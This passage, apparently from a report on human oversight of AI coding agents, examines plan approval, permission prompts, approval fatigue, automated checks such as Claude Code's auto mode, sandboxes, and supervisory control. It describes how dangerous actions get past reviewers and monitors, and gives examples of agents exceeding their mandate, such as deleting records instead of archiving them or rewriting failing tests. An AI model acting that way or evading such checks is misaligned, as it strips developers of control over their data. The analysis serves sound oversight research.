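Coding agents can also skip steps, reorder them or add new ones. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a research coding agent, with four language models. In some runs, the agent received a standard plan for fixing a bug: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and check the patch. In others, the researchers repeated this plan at intervals, removed, added or reordered steps, or gave the agent no plan. The plan is only part of the model's instructions, and nothing forces the agent to follow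 it. The paper suggests that the plan's influence may fade as error messages and file contents accumulate during a run.

They scored how well each run complied with its plan by combining three fractions:

compliance = (coverage × order × focus)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out. Order is the share that it began in the right sequence. Focus is the number of planned phases divided by the total number of phases, planned or added. An agent that finds the code, patches it and checks the patch, but skips the planned step of reproducing the bug, has a coverage of 3/4, an order of 3/4 and a focus of 1, which gives a compliance of about 0.83.

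Compliance with the plan varied between models. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, while Devstral-small followed the planned phases in order but added others. Average compliance was 13% lower on a harder set of issues. Runs that solved the issue generally complied better than runs that failed, but this may be because both are easier on easy issues. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and improved success, which is better evidence that following this plan helped. However, a poor plan led to worse results than no plan.

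This evidence is only indirectly relevant to plan approval. The plan was a general routine that the researchers put in the agent's instructions, not a specific proposal that a developer had read and approved. The four models were also not the strongest available in 2026. The score shows which phases took place, but not what the agent did in them, so an agent that patched the wrong file would still score 1 if it went through all the phases in order.

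For the invoice developer, the content matters more than the order. Suppose she approves a plan to move duplicate records to an archive. At action 43 the agent finds it lacks permission to write there, and at action 44 it deletes the records instead. From the agent's position, this is a reasonable way to get rid of the duplicates, but she never approved it. If she later treats the plan as proof of what was done, she will think the records are safe.

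### Approving the plan again when it changes

One solution is to make the agent stop when it needs to depart from the plan, show the developer what has changed, and wait for her to approve the new version. In the example, the agent would report at action 43 that it cannot write to the archive. She could then give it permission, ask a colleague to move the records, or tell it to leave them alone. She would need to read only the changed step and any later steps that depend on it.

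HULA's engineers asked to move back and forth between planning and coding, and participants in He and colleagues' study wanted something similar. They could not revise the plan once execution had begun, so those who noticed that the currency plan lacked a step could not add it. The researchers propose a workflow in which people can correct the plan and its execution together, but they did not test it.

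The difficult part is deciding which changes to the plan need new approval, because agents constantly learn things the plan did not cover. If the invoice agent had to stop whenever it opened an unlisted file or ran an extra test, the developer would soon be back to approving single actions, which plan approval was meant to avoid. But an agent allowed to decide which changes are important might treat deletion as a minor substitute for archiving. A workable rule might require new approval when the agent changes its diagnosis, would alter data or a part of the system outside the plan, or replaces a reversible action with an irreversible one.

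The harness can enforce some of this without relying on the agent. If the approved plan allows the agent to move records to an archive but not delete them, the harness can block a deletion command and ask the developer. A changed diagnosis is harder to detect, because it may appear only in the reasons the agent gives for its edits, or nowhere at all. Running a long plan a few steps at a time, as some developers in Huang and colleagues' study did, gives the developer regular chances to notice such a change even if the agent does not report it.

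Re-approval does not help when the plan was wrong from the start. If the developer has approved deleting every second invoice for the same amount, the agent can delete the corrected invoices without departing from the plan.

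## Approving each action as the agent works

A permission prompt, which asks the developer to allow or refuse a single action, gives her a last chance to catch a mistake she missed in the plan. In the invoice run, a prompt at action 44 would let her refuse the deletion and save the records. For this to work, she has to recognise from the prompt that the deletion is harmful, and still be paying attention after dozens of prompts about harmless actions.

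### What triggers a prompt and what it shows

A harness follows rules about which actions need permission. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company's agent originally asked before every file write and shell command. A shell command is text that makes the computer run a program, for instance to delete a file or start the tests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six harnesses and found that three, including OpenAI's Codex, let the agent edit files inside the project without asking. Most of the six check shell commands against a list of patterns to decide whether to allow the command, refuse it or ask the user.

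Under Claude Code's original rules, the invoice developer might see about 40 prompts, because the agent mostly reads during its first 20 actions and then starts to edit files and run commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line. The developer can usually allow the command once, refuse it, or tell the harness to stop asking about similar commands. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a small script and included an option to stop asking about the editing command in general, which would grant far more permission than the task needed.

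### Why one command says little about its effect

The same command can do different things in different projects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", which removes temporary files and rebuilds a program. A separate file in the project determines what the command removes. The approval prompt would look the same in both of the paper's example projects, but the command deletes only a folder of build results in one, and the source code and the project's history in the other.

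A harmless-looking command can also complete a harmful sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and later asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can tell that sending it breaks the instruction.

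The duplicate-invoice run has the same problem. Suppose action 40 saves the deletion command in a script and action 44 runs the script. The developer has little reason to refuse action 40, because creating a file does not change the database, and the prompt for action 44 may show only the script's name.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether more information helps. They divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt, and each person judged six unsafe and six legitimate requests.

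| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

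Most of the improvement came from adding information. Whether stating the combined effect helped further is uncertain, because the estimated difference of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval that includes zero. The statement didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests both with it and with the log. The researchers also describe their analysis as exploratory. The best prompt took about twice as long to answer as the simplest one, which for 40 prompts would mean about 22 minutes instead of 11. A developer is more likely to accept the extra time for three important actions than for every edit.

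### Attention over a long run

Psychologists have studied this kind of task since the 1940s, when radar operators had to watch for faint signals for hours. In a 1948 experiment, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in regular steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed more double steps after the first half hour, and researchers call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement. Making targets rare also makes people miss more of them. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching cluttered images for tools missed a far larger share of the tools when only 1% of the images contained one than when half did.

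A radar operator can miss a signal, but a developer cannot overlook a permission prompt, because the agent waits until she responds. She can, however, answer it without reading it. If one prompt in 500 is dangerous, someone who approves everything is right 99.8% of the time. Because nearly all her approvals turn out well, she gets little warning that she has stopped paying attention.

Many developers say they don't always read permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a larger group for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default, with some giving more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to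 click something".

Respondents relaxed more about some requests than others. About three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to save attention, but it helps only when a dangerous action looks risky or out of place. These are self-reports, so people may be less careful in practice.

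*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports similar accounts from 12 regular AI users, some of whom approved commands while caring only about the end result. In a later experiment, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent and were often highly confident even when they had missed defects that caused no visible failure.

### What Claude Code's users do

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Neither post explains the difference, so the increase is weak evidence that people became less careful.

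A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If 97% of the commands are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them. Anthropic accepts that most commands are probably routine, but suspects that many users approve them by reflex, partly because users reject 39% of plans. Plans, however, contain more to object to.

According to Anthropic's data on settings, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule by June 2026 that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, and 5% allow every shell command, though it is unclear whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Permission to run any Python program is almost as broad as permission to run any command, because such a program can delete files or change a database. At some point, 62% of users had turned prompts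 off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Users' handling of approvals contributed to 105 of these. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt had not made the command's effect clear (some reports involved both). The collection includes only reported problems, so it cannot show how often such choices lead to harm.

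### An experiment with a planted command

To measure how well people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's response. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which an automated check, rather than the user, reviews actions.

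The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the automated check stopped 937, or 89.0%. The check stopped 800 commands that testers approved, and testers stopped six that the check allowed. Subtraction gives the other two combinations:

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
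| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the check or a tester could block a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone. The testers caught six of the 116 commands the check missed. At their overall rate they would have caught about 16, so the commands that were hard for the check seem to have been hard for people too.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not report how many testers reached 50 prompts or whether the dangerous commands appeared at random points. Hasty testers may get through more prompts, which could explain part of the fall. Fatigue cannot be the whole problem, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they were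 fresh. Showing the invoice developer three prompts instead of 40 might keep her more alert, but by these figures she would still need better information in each one.

Small differences in reliability matter more when a run contains several dangerous commands. If a reviewer stops each one with probability *s*, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* commands gets through is

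1 − *s*ⁿ

| Dangerous commands in the run | At least one passes, at the testers' rate | At least one passes, at the check's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 11% |
| 3 | 99.7% | about 30% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | about 69% |

A check that stops 89% of dangerous commands is therefore much better than the testers, but not enough to protect a database by itself. In a real run, a reviewer's mistakes would probably not be independent. If the invoice agent's dangerous actions all follow from one wrong diagnosis, a reviewer who believes the diagnosis may allow them all. The chance that at least one gets through is then lower than in the table, but when one does, others are more likely to get through too.

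### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it published the results while announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers were also working outside their own projects. A developer who sees a command to delete her own company's records has more to lose and knows more about what they contain, so she might well do better. But each tester met a dangerous command within a single session, and such commands may be much rarer in everyday work, which would make them easier to miss.

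The experiment counted only how many dangerous commands each reviewer stopped, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The version described in the earlier post wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, which partly addresses this objection. At that rate, a developer would see about one mistaken block in every four runs of 60 actions.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in experience or the work they did. And because the figures cover only flagged sessions, auto mode's rate would look lower if more of its flags were false alarms,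 even if the agent did just as much harm.

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment with planted commands. The closest comparison is Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or deleting an old timesheet. Participants who had to approve each action individually stopped far more of the unwanted ones than Anthropic's testers did. So did the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study who saw only a short description.

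| Experiment | How common the bad requests were | Share that people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding work | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

Research on rare targets would predict this pattern, although the experiments also differed in their participants, tasks and wording. The 13.6% figure therefore measures what people do when they are prompted repeatedly and nearly everything they see is harmless, rather than a fixed limit on human judgement.

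The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constantly asking people for approval does not make agents safe. He also points out that the automated check still missed 11% of the commands, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider claims about security.

### Dangerous actions that look like part of the task

The planted commands were clearly dangerous, but deleting records in response to a complaint about duplicate invoices can look like part of the job. In the earlier post, Anthropic tested its check on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than an employee wanted. The check missed about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

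In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not necessarily given it permission to overwrite the history of a shared branch. The invoice ticket could be misread the same way, since it is a request to stop the emails, with no mention of deleting anything.

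*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on tasks that left the target, scale or risk of an action unclear. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked. More than a third of all actions in the test were of a kind that its check did not review. The researchers do not think this contradicts Anthropic's figure of 17%, because they made their tasks ambiguous on purpose. Anthropic has since changed the check, so the 81.0% figure may not describe the current version.

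In the August post, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People approved 86% of dangerous commands in the experiment, but they were clicking through a stream of prompts. The experiment did not measure how well people examine a single deletion with a list of the affected records, which is a very different task. For the invoice run, the advice would mean leaving the routine actions to the check and giving the developer time and detail to review the migration, the deletion and the push.

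### Automated checks as the new default

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Auto mode checks actions against the user's request and against rules about destructive actions and actions that affect outside systems. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness returns to asking the user for approval. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* claims that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

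For most actions, this moves the developer from in the loop to on the loop, or out of it if she does something else while the agent works. Codex offers a similar automated reviewer. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a study of five commercial agents, finds that such a reviewer is often the only alternative to frequent prompts, and that users may have little or no control over it.

One compromise is for the check to handle clear cases and send doubtful ones to a person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a human reviewer who tires, and in that model, sending the reviewer more actions can make the whole system less safe. Yan's experiment with human participants shows another limit of the compromise. In one condition, an automated reviewer detected all seven unwanted actions and sent them to the participants, who still approved 46.1% of them.

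### Sandboxes and workspaces that can be undone

Another way to reduce the number of prompts is to limit the damage an action can do. A sandbox restricts the files and network connections available to the agent's commands. The agent can then edit and test freely inside it, and the harness needs to request approval only when a command must reach something outside. Zhong and colleagues' reports suggest that this would help. Of the 207 that described actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved harm beyond the project folder.

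Sandboxes can block legitimate work, such as a test that needs the network. Many harnesses then offer to rerun the command without the sandbox, and repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off. A sandbox also does not protect anything inside it, so an agent allowed to write to the project folder can still delete the project.

A reversible workspace addresses that last weakness. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, which stores an agent's file changes separately until the user accepts them. It takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can inspect what changed and return to an earlier state. The user must still approve access to sensitive files, because nobody can undo the disclosure of a password. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks,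 agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS, with fewer interruptions.

Wu and colleagues combine this idea with an automated check. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated environment, then gives a model a short report of what the command did. If the model rejects the result, Caper restores the previous state. In 102 tests where an ordinary-looking tool would delete or overwrite an important file, harm occurred in 7.8% with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Both teams evaluated their own designs, but the results support the idea that human and automated reviewers judge an action better from its effects than from its text.

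Neither system could reverse everything in the invoice run. YoloFS covers only files on the developer's computer, and the company's invoice table is probably on a server. Caper cuts off the network because it cannot undo effects outside its isolated environment. A copy of the database would give the table similar protection. The agent could try the migration and the deletion on the copy without asking, and the prompt asking the developer to approve changes to the live table could then list the records that the deletion removed from the copy.

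## Watching and interrupting a running agent

Once an agent stops asking for permission, the developer's main job is to monitor it and step in when something looks wrong. Plant operators and pilots did this kind of work, called supervisory control, long before programmers did. The developer has to notice mistakes without being prompted, stop the agent in time, and understand the run well enough to correct them.

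### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), is the best-known account of how supervising an automatic system affects people. She wrote mainly about industrial plants in which a computer ran the process. Designers who thought people unreliable automated whatever they could, which usually left the operator to monitor the system and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

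Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. It also requires knowing what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge called this knowledge "working storage". It consists of the predictions and decisions an operator has already made about the process, not the raw readings. It takes time to build up, so operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been monitoring lacks this feel and has very little information to go on if she has to act quickly. Researchers now call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

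Bainbridge cited Mackworth's vigilance studies as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot watch for rare faults for long. An alarm can detect the faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write a log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. A computer also makes decisions faster than an operator can check them, so the operator can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. Yet designers often installed the computer because they did not trust human judgement.

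The invoice developer could lose working storage in much the same way. If she had investigated the duplicates herself, by action 20 she would know which explanations she had ruled out and which log entries had puzzled her. If she watches the agent instead, she sees only its conclusion and perhaps a summary of its reasons. When the agent finds at action 43 that it cannot write to the archive, she has to decide what to do with records she has never looked at.

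Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until the problem is out of control, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Coding agents often hide failures too, because they usually respond to an error by trying something else, and a run full of these workarounds can look smooth to a person watching it.

### Stopping an agent is easier than stopping a plant

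Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's studies. She thought the out-of-the-loop problem was most serious for processes that operators cannot simply switch off, such as an aircraft in flight. Where a shutdown is simple and cheap, she recommended shutting down automatically. A coding agent is easier to pause than a chemical plant, because a harness can hold the agent's next action for an hour with almost no ill effect. The record of the run also remains readable, so the developer can rebuild much of the missing knowledge before acting.

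This does not help when an action finishes before the developer can react, and the deletion at action 44 might take less than a second. For failures that fast, Bainbridge saw no role for a human operator. She wanted a reliable automatic response, and she thought nobody should build the process if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. In the invoice run, the harness therefore has to hold the deletion until someone approves it, however closely the developer is watching. Stopping the agent can also do damage, since interrupting a migration halfway might leave the invoice table in a state that neither the old program nor the new one can use.

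Loss of skill is a slower problem. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Most developers who supervise agents today learned by writing and debugging code themselves, so they may be in the same position as those operators. She suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. She added that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might require the greatest investment in training.

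### How often Claude Code's users interrupt it

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions in its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with roughly 750 sessions behind them. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from about 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until the agent finishes, asks something or is stopped by the user.

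The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to look away. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 during the study. A run like the invoice agent's would probably be far longer than the median turn, so the median is little guide to how people supervise such runs.

On the most complex goals, Claude stopped to ask for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while users interrupted it in 7.1%. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information (21%) and clarifying a vague request (13%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow or stuck.

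Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions as a change of strategy. According to The Decoder's summary, new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This explanation is plausible, because a new user who dislikes an action can refuse it at the prompt instead of interrupting.

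The same figures could also arise if experienced users give the agent longer tasks. If people interrupted at a constant rate per minute, turns a little less than twice as long would raise the share of turns interrupted from 5% to 9%, with no change in how closely anyone watched. Another study by Anthropic found that Claude did more work per instruction for people with more expertise in the subject of their task. Over seven months, use of Claude Code also shifted from debugging towards carrying out whole tasks. Expertise in a subject is not the same as experience with the tool, but both findings make it risky to compare turns as if they all contained similar work.

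Another possibility is that the experienced users were different people from the start. The sample included only those who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the following February had averaged about five a day. Users who disliked the tool, or found it tiring to supervise, had probably left or used it less. Following the same users over time would separate a change in habits from a change in who remains. One measure also counts sessions and the other counts turns, so the averages cannot show that the people who had turned approvals off were the ones interrupting. Not everyone who stops approving actions starts monitoring them, since developers have said in interviews that they rarely watch their agents and that they restart a run instead of redirecting it.

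Anthropic cautions that part of the rise in auto-approval may reflect people adjusting the settings to suit preferences they already had, since Claude Code then required manual approval by default. It also thinks that changes in the mix of users and a move from hobby projects to more tightly defined work after the holidays may have affected the length of turns. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default, so fewer new users have to choose to give up manual approval, and the same comparison would now mean something different.

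Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions could mean that the agent needed less correction or that employees checked it less, though the higher success rate makes the first explanation more likely. Any interruption rate is ambiguous in this way because it doesn't measure how often people should have stepped in.

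### How many agents one person can supervise

If an agent needs attention only now and then, a developer can supervise several. Robotics researchers have a formula for how many, which they call fan-out. In the version by Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, a robot works acceptably for a time *N* after its operator turns away, and then needs her attention for a time *I*. It therefore takes up a fraction *I* / (*I* + *N*) of her time. The number of robots that would fill all her time is the inverse of that fraction:

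fan-out = (*N* + *I*) / *I* = *N* / *I* + 1

An agent that can run alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention takes up a fifth of the developer's time, so she can supervise five. If she needs another 5 minutes to recover the context, each intervention takes 10 minutes and she can supervise only three. The agents would have to run alone for 40 minutes for her to supervise five again.

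Olsen and Goodrich divide the time *I* into four parts: choosing which robot to attend to, understanding its situation, planning what it should do next, and expressing that plan as an instruction. They think the second part, context acquisition, probably limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots are. A developer who returns to a coding agent after half an hour on a different agent's ticket can type "archive the records instead" in a few seconds, but needs much longer to work out why the agent wants to delete them.

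### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the agents need help at evenly spaced moments. In practice, two will sometimes need it at once, and one has to wait. Suppose the developer has five agents and both times vary randomly around the same averages of 20 and 5 minutes. A standard queueing calculation with exponentially distributed times then gives an average of 3.2 agents working, 0.8 being helped and 1.0 waiting. With even spacing, four would be working and none waiting. The developer would also be idle about a fifth of the time, when all five agents are running.

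Interventions also take longer when there are more agents, because the user needs more time to choose the one that most needs help and to remember what each was doing. Extra agents may add nothing if the work does not divide well. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of sending several robots after one target. Similarly, five agents editing the same invoicing code could easily interfere with each other.

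People may not leave a robot alone for as long as it could manage. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured how long simulated robots could work unattended, and found that people consistently left them alone for less time than that. Users redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it shorter tasks because they did not trust it with long ones. To estimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once, they instead measured how long robots were active between instructions and divided that by the time each interaction took. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) reports that the two most common models still overestimate fan-out. Its own model separates how long a robot can work alone from how long a person thinks it can, and predicts that the bigger the gap between them, the further actual fan-out falls below the maximum.

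For coding agents, the more dangerous error is probably to leave them alone for too long. The simplest robots in these papers stop when they hit an obstacle, so it is obvious when they need help. The invoice agent keeps going after a wrong diagnosis while tests pass, so it may seem able to run alone for an hour when it needed help after a few minutes. Olsen and Goodrich recognised a version of this problem in robots, which can move rapidly towards a target while entering a dead end. But the formula, like Zhou and colleagues' checkpoint model, counts only time, so it ignores irreversible harm.

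### Pausing, rewinding and editing a run

Better tools can shorten each intervention. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool for developers of agent teams. It lets a user pause the agents, step through their messages one at a time and send new ones. Because AGDebugger saves the agents' state before each message, the user can also go back to an earlier message, rewrite it and let the run continue from there. The old version stays on the screen as a separate branch, so she can compare the two.

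Epperson and colleagues tested the tool on two runs in which a team of five agents had answered a question wrongly. One question was how many at-bats the New York Yankee with the most walks had in the 1977 season. The runs had 71 and 90 messages and more than 6,000 words each. In the first study, six people had 15 minutes per run to identify the errors, once with AGDebugger and once with a reduced version that could not rewind. With the full tool, they read for about 10 minutes before trying an edit. They described the errors equally well with both versions, although five of the six preferred the full one.

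In the second study, eight other people received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer one run to the right answer. They made 24 edits, 14 of which added more specific instructions. Only two people succeeded, and both had edited a message near the beginning. One told the agents to use code instead of searching the web, and the other had them sort a table first. Later edits often had no clear effect, possibly because the model was still responding to everything before them. One frustrated participant used capital letters to tell the agents not to summarise a whole page. Participants also could not always tell whether an edit had worked, because a model can give different answers to the same input.

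The success rate is not very reliable with so few people. But the conditions were in some ways easier than real supervision, because everyone knew that the run had failed, and the second group also knew where. The invoice developer would have to discover both herself. The ten minutes of reading are a warning for anyone applying the fan-out formula, though the developer would presumably need less time for a run she had been following.

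*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for supervising agents while they work, mostly on the web. The user sees a progress bar and a live view of the agent's browser, and can pause the agent, take over the browser and hand it back. She can also run several tasks at once, with a red dot marking any that need her attention. The tool checks whether each action is irreversible before the agent takes it. Uploading a file always requires approval, scrolling never does, and a language model decides uncertain cases such as clicking a button.

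Twelve people used it for an hour, supervising three tasks at the same time: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing aquarium ticket prices. They gave it a respectable 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, but only five said they would like to use it often. Several wanted to leave tasks in the background, and one said that "watching what it's doing the whole time .. defeats the whole purpose." Four found it easy to pick up a task again, one with help from the tool's summaries, but two found it hard to work out what had happened while they were away. Four wanted to change a completed step and rerun the task from there, which AGDebugger allows.

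Some participants noticed a problem and let it pass. One saw that the agent had found only five of the six recipes and decided that five would do. Another realised that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website for the prices, but trusted the answer anyway. That is reasonable when the stakes are this low, but it shows that noticing an error and intervening are separate steps. A tool that makes errors easier to see helps only with the first.

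Mozannar and colleagues also used a simulated user to measure the value of help, on 162 questions that require web searches and other tools. The agents answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each question. They asked for help during only 10% of the tasks, but the simulated user also commented on their plans at the start and supplied the final answer itself in 18% of tasks. The simulated user never interrupted a run, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of interrupting.

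Neither team tested its tool on supervising changes to a large program. Epperson and colleagues also acknowledge that rewinding can't undo some actions, such as sending an email. AGDebugger restores the agents to roughly where they were, but not everything they have changed. A coding tool would also need to restore test databases and the project's files, which YoloFS restores from snapshots. Otherwise, the invoice developer could return the agent to action 20, before it had edited anything, but the program would still contain the edits from the abandoned branch.

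### Telling the supervisor when to look

A developer who works on something else while the agent runs needs a signal to come back. Magentic-UI shows a red dot when the agent needs her input, but this does not help if the agent has made a mistake it has not detected. Alarms that do not depend on the agent detecting its own mistakes could cover some of these cases. In July 2026, OpenAI described monitoring an agent's actions as a sequence instead of judging each one separately. This could catch combinations of actions that each look harmless, as in the supplier invoice example that Hossain and colleagues describe.

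In the invoice run, the harness could raise an alarm when the agent fails to archive records and its next command deletes them. It could also do so when a command would change far more rows than planned, or when the agent rewrites a test that has just failed.

An alarm that sounds too often has the same drawback as a permission prompt. Bainbridge warned that too many flashing red lights would confuse operators. Olsen and Goodrich describe a security system that shows a guard whichever camera detects the most movement, so during a windstorm it shows him trees. An alarm is also more useful if it pauses the run, because a developer who is notified during a meeting will not stop action 44.

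## Reviewing finished code when agents write most of it

A developer who has not watched an agent work first sees its code in a pull request. In the experiments on single patches, people had half an hour to judge a change in one place and still accepted many incorrect patches. An agent's pull request may change dozens of files, and nobody on the team wrote any of those changes. If the reviewer asks for a correction, the agent may also rewrite parts she has already checked, so she has to read the whole change again. Agents are also producing more pull requests for her to review.

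Code review traditionally relies on an author who can explain the change. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, found that most initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. For AI-written ones, they paid more attention to the size of the change and the expertise of the person who had prompted the agent. But they reported much the same checks and technical reasons for stopping a review in both cases. The answers are self-reported, so actual reviews may differ.

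### How 17 developers oversee their agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents every day, and 13 had at least seven years' programming experience. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer, partly because developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential work. Most participants had generous AI budgets and gave their agents fairly small tasks. The interviews show what some experienced, well-equipped users do, but not how common each habit is.

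The researchers found four forms of oversight. Before assigning a task, developers set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They then planned with the agent, often dividing the work into small pieces. While it ran, they could monitor it and step in. Afterwards they reviewed the result, which was the form of oversight they discussed most. The interviewer had asked what developers did before, during and after a run, so this division partly reflects the questions.

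Most participants never chose to look at an agent's reasoning during a run, and the others usually only glanced at it. Some suspected a problem when a run took unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues think there was little to watch because the tasks were small. A 60-action run would give developers more to watch. Because the participants monitored so little, they had to catch most mistakes in the final review.

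Participants found it hard to review code the agent had written. One compared it to reading someone else's handwriting, and another spent quite a while changing a font size because the code was unfamiliar. Two complained about having to review everything again each time the agent regenerated the code. How carefully participants reviewed depended on the stakes. A developer whose code had to fit into a larger system read every line, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

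### Four shortcuts in review

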